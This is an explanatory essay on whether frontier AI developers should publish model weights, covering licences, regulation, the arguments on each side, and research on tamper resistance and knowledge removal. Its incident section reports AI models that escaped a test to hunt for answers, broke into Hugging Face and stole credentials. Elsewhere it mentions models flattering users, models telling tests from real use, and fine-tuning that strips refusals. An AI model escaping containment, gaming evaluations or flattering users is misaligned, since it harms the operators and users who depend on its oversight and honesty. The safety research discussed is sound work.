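# The debate over publishing the weights of frontier AI models

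## What does publishing a model's weights mean, and who does it now?

Once trained, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts each number until the model predicts the text well. Afterwards the numbers stay fixed, and every answer comes from arithmetic on the user's question and the weights. Anyone who has the file and the necessary hardware can therefore run the model. The debate over open weights is about whether the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, should let anyone download that file.

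After the first round of training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. This teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as for help with a bioweapon. Developers of closed models add other safeguards on their own servers, such as filters that scan questions and answers, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and bans. Of these safeguards, only the refusals are part of the published file, and anyone who has the file can try to remove them by fine-tuning the model on examples of their own.

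### From closed service to open source

Outsiders can use a closed model only as a service, by sending queries through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software). Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* puts Claude and ChatGPT at the closed end of a spectrum. At the other end are open-source models, whose developers publish the weights, training data and code so that others can study how the models were made or rebuild them.

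Open-weight models fall in between. The developer publishes the trained weights and may keep everything else private. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the models of DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) as open-weight. His examples of real open-source models come mostly from research groups and include Ai2's OLMo, which he helped build, and EleutherAI's Pythia. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and open source because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the training data. People often use "open source" for the whole range, which causes confusion.

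Weights also come with licences. DeepSeek's models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, and Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. Both licences let people use, change and resell the model almost freely. Under more restrictive licences, companies that sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. Meta's licences also forbid certain uses. Lambert does not count such restrictive licences as open source, and adds that courts have yet to test many of their terms.

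### What the developer gives up

The step from closed to downloadable matters most to the policy dispute. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call a model open if its weights are widely available, even if its code and data are withheld or its licence restricts its use. They define it this way because, they argue, many of the risks people attribute to open models begin when the developer loses exclusive control of the weights. They name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones.

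Publishing a model's weights gives more people access to it, perhaps more than the developer intended. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but copies were soon circulating online. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. Users can also customise the model far more freely than a closed one. They can fine-tune it, prune parts of it, or quantise it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but they decide which changes to allow.

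Users can run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company. The developer cannot take the model back. It can ask download sites to remove the file, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on. The developer also cannot see what anyone does with the model, and so cannot moderate it. Safety researchers worry about local use because nobody else sees the prompts, although the hospital values it for much the same reason.

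In practice, hardware requirements lessen some of this. According to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model yet at its release. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars in equipment, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Many users therefore rent the model from a hosting company. Hosts know which models they serve, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. But a determined user doesn't have to use a host, and some strong models are becoming easier to run on one's own hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running an 816-billion-parameter model on two linked Apple desktop computers.

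### Releases since 2023

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and a volunteer collaboration published those of BLOOM in 2022, but the present dispute took shape around a series of releases that began with LLaMA in 2023. The dates below come from Lambert, except those for Muse Spark Open, which come from Meta.

| Date | Model | Developer | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) | Research use, on application |
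| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral (France) | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | Meta's own licence |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | MIT |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Apache 2.0 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | MIT |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Own licence, revenue threshold |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Own licence, security review for the largest firms |
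| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | Own licence, revenue threshold |

Until the end of 2024, the best-known open-weight models were Meta's. Mistral was the European challenger, and followed Mistral 7B with the larger Mixtral in December 2023. That changed with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Webster, R1 showed that China was less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. OpenAI released gpt-oss seven months later. The pace of releases in China picked up in 2026. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 as a service on August 14 and published the weights two weeks later, and Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Licence terms have tightened a little, with Z.ai moving from the MIT licence in June to a conditional one in August.

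### Who publishes now

CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* describes the field as split between closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones, with DeepSeek and Qwen dominating adoption worldwide. This is roughly true of the most capable models. Anthropic publishes no weights for its Claude models, and OpenAI and Google publish the weights of smaller models but not of their flagships.

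For years Meta was the main American advocate of publishing weights, and it released those of its best models, but its newer Muse series started closed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay on national AI projects, quotes an assessment that found a model at a "high risk" threshold before mitigations and "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. The essay also raises the possibility that Meta will follow a more closed path. Meta has since partly returned to publishing weights. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model of 30 billion parameters, and on October 15 it released the promised weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms the second release.

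Three days earlier, however, Meta had released Muse Wonder. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) reports that Meta describes Wonder as more capable than Spark Open. Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). So Meta still publishes weights, including those of large models, but no longer those of its best one.

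Other American companies have moved in the opposite direction. The startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, with 501 billion parameters, in early October 2026. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever more people run models on their own machines, whoever made the model. Outside the United States and China, the main developer of open-weight models is Mistral. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on its models, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM.

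### The law in the United States

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before publishing weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to addressing the question, but it only told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models but left the decision to release them with the developer. The plan described such models as having "geostrategic value", a phrase that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* repeats.

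A year later the White House set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. If the report is accurate, the government gives less scrutiny to models that nobody can recall after release than to models that their developers can withdraw.

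In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Kimi K3 appeared, officials again discussed ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including regulatory pressure, procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Dozens of technology companies signed an open letter against restrictions on open weights.

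No ban followed. As of mid-October, Zhou found neither an Entity List action against the developers of Chinese open-weight models nor a general prohibition on using the models commercially. Two narrower proposals were before Congress:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, or software that relies on them, with exceptions for purposes such as security research.
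- A section of the Senate's defence authorisation bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It extends to "derivative models", so a contractor could not fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and sell it to the Pentagon.

Neither was law at that point. The rules the administration issued in November concern remote access to American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), and do not restrict the use of downloaded models.

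Requiring a license to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing regime should include free-speech protections either way.

### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models but partly exempts open ones. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, licences that require separate commercial terms for some uses do not qualify,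 so Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open probably fall outside the exemption.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is above that threshold, at about 3.8 × 10^25 by Meta's figure. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Reporting incidents is harder when copies run on machines that the developer cannot monitor.

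### China's position

Beijing has so far let Chinese companies publish their models' weights. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but he also asked for security and controllability, and closed with a call for better measures against loss of control. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, though some observers thought it settled the matter. He thinks the government has tolerated release so far because open models win goodwill abroad, bring Chinese startups investment and talent, and help companies that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model. He does not expect fear of dissidents to prompt a crackdown, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a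 likelier trigger.

That same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the main provisions would ban the export of AI technology that generates or alters malicious code and restrict the export of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

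China's proposed export controls are more lenient toward open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for new open-source releases. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences, in most cases as soon as the exporter files, in its answers to the press, published in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It is less clear how the rules would treat a general-purpose model that is also very good at finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 is an obvious candidate, but the proposal does not name it.

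The public consultation ran until November 15. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register before transferring them. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered for open release within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The immediate effect for those two companies seems to be that the government learns of a release in advance.

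## Why do supporters want frontier weights published, and what do critics answer?

The classic case for release is *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Zuckerberg compared AI with operating systems, where Linux, which anyone could modify, overtook the closed versions of Unix that companies sold. He expected open models to win too, because customers want to adapt a model to their own needs, protect their data, spend less and avoid depending on one supplier. He also argued that release would spread power more widely and make AI safer, since many more people could examine the models. He thought governments and large institutions could keep deliberate misuse by criminals in check as long as everyone had similar models, because the institutions would have more computing power.

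Zuckerberg has since become more selective. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns. SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted this with his commitment to openness a year earlier. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Zuckerberg changed direction again in August 2026 with an essay of more than 6,000 words. He warned of a future in which a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). But he promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

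### Control by a few companies or states

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chair of AMI Labs, an AI company he started, has campaigned on this point for years. In a speech at the United Nations in June, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants and that every assistant has biases. He argued that if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all the assistants, they will influence what everyone else learns about politics and culture. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that people want a varied press. Most countries cannot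 afford to train a model from scratch, so he thinks they need open ones to adapt.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, suspects the motives of his rivals OpenAI and Anthropic in calling for regulation. He says regulation would cement monopolies, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

The best reply is that publishing weights distributes a finished model but not the means to make the next one. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition that LeCun advises, accepts this in *Project Tapestry* (2026), noting that a small number of companies still control the infrastructure, data and design decisions behind open-weight models, and that "almost no one shapes the process." As a remedy, it proposes that partners around the world train one shared model, each on its own data and computers, and exchange updates to the weights instead of the data. So even people on LeCun's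 side see release as only part of the answer. It protects users from losing access to a model, but gives them little say in how later models are made.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about another kind of concentration. He writes in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that his main fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States. The most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Open models would check such a state only if they were about as capable as its secret model.

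LeCun gives little weight to the risks of wide access. In the same speech he called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on AI to limits on the printing press in the 15th century. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with runaway AI agents came from poor oversight and badly designed test environments. His confidence comes partly from his view that today's language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, except in coding and mathematics. That exception matters because breaking into computers is largely a coding problem. The printing press comparison is also weak, because an AI agent can carry out instructions that a press could only spread.

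### Many eyes

Supporters often say that open models will be safer for the same reason open-source software is. Thousands of programmers read Linux's code, find its flaws and fix them. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) argues that outside researchers can likewise examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

The analogy with open-source software holds in part. Outsiders can test an open model as hard as they like, without a provider's permission, and publish what they find. But while a programmer can read source code and see what each line does, nobody can read a model's behaviour directly off its weights, so researchers have to run experiments. They usually don't have the training data either, so they may be unable to trace where a strange behaviour came from. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source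 software, insists on the distinction between open weights and open source in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). Michael Frank replies in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that most users can do without the training data and still get the benefits of cost, customisation and auditing. He is probably right about users, but his point applies less to someone looking for the cause of a flaw.

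Repair is a bigger problem for the analogy with open-source software. When Linux developers fix a security hole, they publish an update, and people install it because the hole puts their own machines at risk. A model's developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot change the copies people already have. This hardly matters for flaws that users want fixed, such as writing insecure code or leaking confidential information, because they will download the new version. But if the flaw is that the model will help plan an attack, the people who value that help will keep the old one. Experience with open-source software is therefore good evidence about accidents and errors, but much weaker evidence about misuse.

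### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters gained a concrete example in July 2026, when Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent uploaded a dataset rigged to run code on the server that processed it, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

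Hugging Face then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account of the incident, names the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. The security team used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, which usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept attacker data and credentials on the company's systems.

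Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an emergency. The company adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The attack came from OpenAI's own models, not from criminals with an open model. OpenAI's models had got out of a test and were looking for the answers to it.

The Hugging Face case supports a narrower conclusion than publishing the weights of every frontier model. GLM-5.2 was already available and good enough, though it was not the world's strongest model. A provider of closed models could also vet security teams in advance and relax its filters for them. That would have dealt with the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive logs to another company in the middle of an attack. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, made a further argument for open models,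 that companies can build defences on one without fearing that its developer will suddenly retire it (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*). He was promoting Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights Mistral published on October 29. Mistral advertises the model as strong at both attack and defence in cybersecurity, and attackers can download it too.

### Research on safety

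Safety researchers want weights for their own work because a closed model mostly limits them to studying its answers to questions. With the weights, they can examine the calculations inside the model, fine-tune it to see how its safeguards fail, and let others repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later. Kapoor and colleagues count this deeper inspection among the main benefits of open models.

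Critics answer that developers can give researchers access without publishing the weights to everyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger and co-authors, accepts that publication brings outside oversight and faster progress, and that it has usually done more good than harm. But it argues that the risks of some future models could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, so it considers other ways of sharing models. For example, a developer could let selected researchers work with the weights on its own computers.

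That arrangement is weak because the developer chooses who examines its product and can set conditions on what they study. Public release removes that control. However, much research doesn't need the newest models and can use the many good ones that anyone can already download. Researchers studying dangerous abilities that weaker models lack need frontier weights the most. Their case for access is strong, but those abilities are also the main reason not to publish the weights.

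### Cost, privacy and independence

The practical arguments for open models, such as lower cost, are the least disputed. Frank describes an American startup founder who cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to zero, though that figure presumably excludes hardware. He also describes Lindy, an AI assistant company that replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money.

Privacy can matter more than price. In *Mistral CEO*, Stan (2026) reports Mensch's warning to businesses that closed providers retain their data and may compete with them. A company that runs a model on its own machines avoids that risk. Stan also notes that Mensch's advice leads customers to Mistral.

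The summer of 2026 showed why independence from hosted models matters. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the US government flagged a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, Anthropic disputed its severity, and export controls then forced Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. LeCun called the block on foreign users "mediaeval" at a trade fair in Paris, as Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. A government can stop a foreign customer from using a hosted model overnight, but it cannot delete a copy on the customer's own servers. Users of open models still depend on someone else to release the next version, as Llama users discovered when Meta turned to closed models.

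None of this requires the weights of the most capable models. The July letter's signatories themselves recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models for the rest. Most businesses could follow that advice with open models that trail the frontier by several months. A country that never wants to depend on a foreign supplier has a stronger reason to want the best models, since without them it would always be behind.

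### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's answer

The letter appeared on July 24, while US officials were discussing limits on Chinese models. The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 organisations a few days later, and by August 2 there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published his answer on July 27.

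The two texts agree on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposes a ban on Chinese open models because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. Both sides want targeted legal measures against the unlawful copying of closed models through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The signatories put more emphasis on protecting distillation as a normal technique, while Amodei wants a crackdown on its industrial-scale use by Chinese companies.

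Supporters and critics disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that in cybersecurity, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength to find and fix weaknesses first. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The balance may well favour defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

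Frank disputes the biological example. He argues that an attacker would also need practical skill, a laboratory, equipment and materials, and that closed models can supply much of the same text. He would strengthen controls on biology itself. The dispute is partly a factual one about how much of an attacker's work a model can do, which neither Frank's list of obstacles nor Amodei's scenario measures.

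The other disagreement is about safeguards. The signatories think that more people working on a model will produce better protections. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and points out that they are very hard to apply to a model once its weights are public. Both could be right, because open weights help researchers invent and test safeguards but also let users remove them.

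Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, in all countries, including China. The signatories prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when less burdensome measures cannot reduce an unacceptable risk. The practical dispute is therefore over who has to produce evidence, and when. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product that the maker can recall, but harder to defend for weights, because the harm would appear after the last chance to withhold them. But a test that open models could not pass would keep their weights private without a formal ban, and Frank fears that a licensing system would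 have that effect.

### Commercial interests

Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Dell sells the servers. Free models lower costs for the startups that signed. Mistral's business depends on customers who want an alternative to closed American services. Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*), and he wants those competitors' customers. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg was open about Meta's interest: Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's platform as it had depended on Apple's.

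Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it sells access to closed models and loses customers like Lindy to free ones. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", as PPC Land reported. Amodei replies that protection from competition has never been his goal, and his opposition to a ban supports that claim. But he favours controls on chips and distillation that would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Commercial interests do not explain every position, since Google and OpenAI signed the letter although their main products are closed.

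The accusations continued in November, when LeCun wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). LeCun was responding to a 2023 video in which Amodei told Congress that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public. The companies that signed the July letter agree with Amodei at least that such a model can't be taken back.

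## Why do safety researchers object, and can safeguards or staged release meet the objection?

Safety researchers start from the point that both camps accept, that nobody can take a published model back. Seger and co-authors gave an early statement of the objection in 2023 in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. For the current one, see Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

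1. Some frontier models will have abilities that could help people do very serious harm.
2. Safeguards that run around a model, such as filters and account bans, stop working once people can download it.
3. Users can train away the safeguards inside the model.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. So if a developer publishes a dangerous model by mistake, the mistake is permanent.

Neither paper opposes open weights in general. Casper and colleagues, who include a researcher at Hugging Face, expect a good future to involve both open and closed models.

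### Which premises people dispute

Few people dispute that safeguards outside the model no longer apply once someone downloads the weights, or that copies stay in circulation. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between closed and open models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

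The premise about dangerous abilities is much more contested. LeCun thinks the dangers are overstated, and Frank doubts that text from a model is what a would-be bioterrorist lacks. However, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than tests showing that the models do provide such help. But the report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no danger is less reassuring than it used to be.

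Evidence already exists for one kind of harm, the making of sexual abuse images of children. Casper's (2025) talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make these images prefer open models because the models run offline, where no moderator can see them. The finding concerns image generators, most of which are far smaller than frontier language models.

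Even if all the premises hold, they give a developer a reason to wait when in doubt, not a reason to keep every capable model closed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI together with Z.ai, that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Casper and colleagues accept, however, that keeping some models closed might hold back science or concentrate a lot of power, and concentrated power can also be hard to undo. A mistaken release, though permanent, also matters less if people could already get the same help elsewhere.

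### How easily safeguards come off

Researchers have removed refusals from open models many times, usually with little effort. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best safeguards that developers add after the main training have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a small batch of examples. Casper's team estimates that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Users can also weaken refusals without meaning to, by fine-tuning a model on harmless data.

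Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered specifically to remove safeguards. He searched for labels that uploaders give such models, so the figure measures how common the practice is, but not how many of the models are capable of anything dangerous or how many people use them for harm.

The largest models are harder to alter. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning a frontier model takes enough computing power and expertise to confine the risk mostly to well-resourced groups. They also acknowledge that one such group can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which people with no special skill can then download. Some protection would remain, because ordinary users would still need the hardware to run the altered model or a host willing to run it for them.

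### Tamper resistance

If safeguards inside the model lasted, the objection would be much weaker. Researchers therefore study tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a model's safeguards withstand before they fail. To measure it, they fine-tune the model on unwanted material, as an attacker would, test it along the way, and record how many training steps or how much text it takes to bring back the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.

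Developers of new defences often report that their methods withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues read the literature as showing that the best defences last several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The results are also hard to compare, because a defence may work under some training settings and fail under others, and most tests ignore other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another.

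Developers report little work on guarding against tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded open language models of 2025, one per organisation. No developer mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Some of the others may have done such work without reporting it.

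### Leaving the knowledge out

Most of these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the biology most relevant to bioweapons. To find that biology, they had another AI model extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version used a small classifier to check flagged documents in the last phase of training, and let nearly half of them back in. This two-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

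The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat-related text. This was more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the most encouraging result in the field, but it has limits. The models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size. The tests used multiple-choice questions about knowledge that serves as a proxy for the dangerous kind. And 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion on which the models were originally trained, so an attacker who had not succeeded by that point could keep training. If the estimate of tens of dollars is right, the cost would deter almost no one. Attackers might struggle to find enough suitable text, but nobody knows how much of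 an obstacle that is.

Users can also get round the filter without any training by putting the missing information into the prompt, for example by pasting in a scientific paper. The filtered model can then answer questions about the paper because it can still read and reason about text it has never seen. A model with a search tool could fetch the paper itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that another defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. However, fine-tuning combined with supplied text beat every defence they tried. A filtered model might still be a worse assistant than one trained on the missing information, since human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

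Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity, though it seems to work for whole fields of science. OpenAI found one version of it ineffective in gpt-oss. Hacking may be the hardest case, because a model needs largely the same knowledge to attack a system as to defend one.

### Knowledge in removable parts

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wants a second version with that knowledge has to pay for another training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get both versions from one run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a research company, and two work at Anthropic.

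A method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, while the shared weights learn from only some of it (about half, in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore collects in those modules, which can later be deleted without removing the rest of the model. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, each with a different combination of subjects. A developer could delete the risky modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model for vetted customers.

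Roland and colleagues tested this on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as effectively as filtering that subject out of the training data, and was about as resistant to hostile fine-tuning. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. Each model's score was the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict text on the subject equally well, so a lower score means more was forgotten. On removed subjects, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85.

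Roland and colleagues suspect that much of the 0.60 score in small models reflects general skill with language rather than remaining knowledge of virology. Consistent with this, the gap between models with and without that knowledge widened as they scaled up from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but GLM-5.3 is far larger, at 753 billion. The simulated attacker was also weak, with about half a million tokens of text, some 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover part of the knowledge, even from filtered models. They also don't know how the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant would affect the separation.

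Anthropic calls the results in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Amodei has nonetheless called the work promising for open-weight safety, as AE Studio announced in a press release. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) takes up the idea for mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.3, which use only some of their parts for each token.

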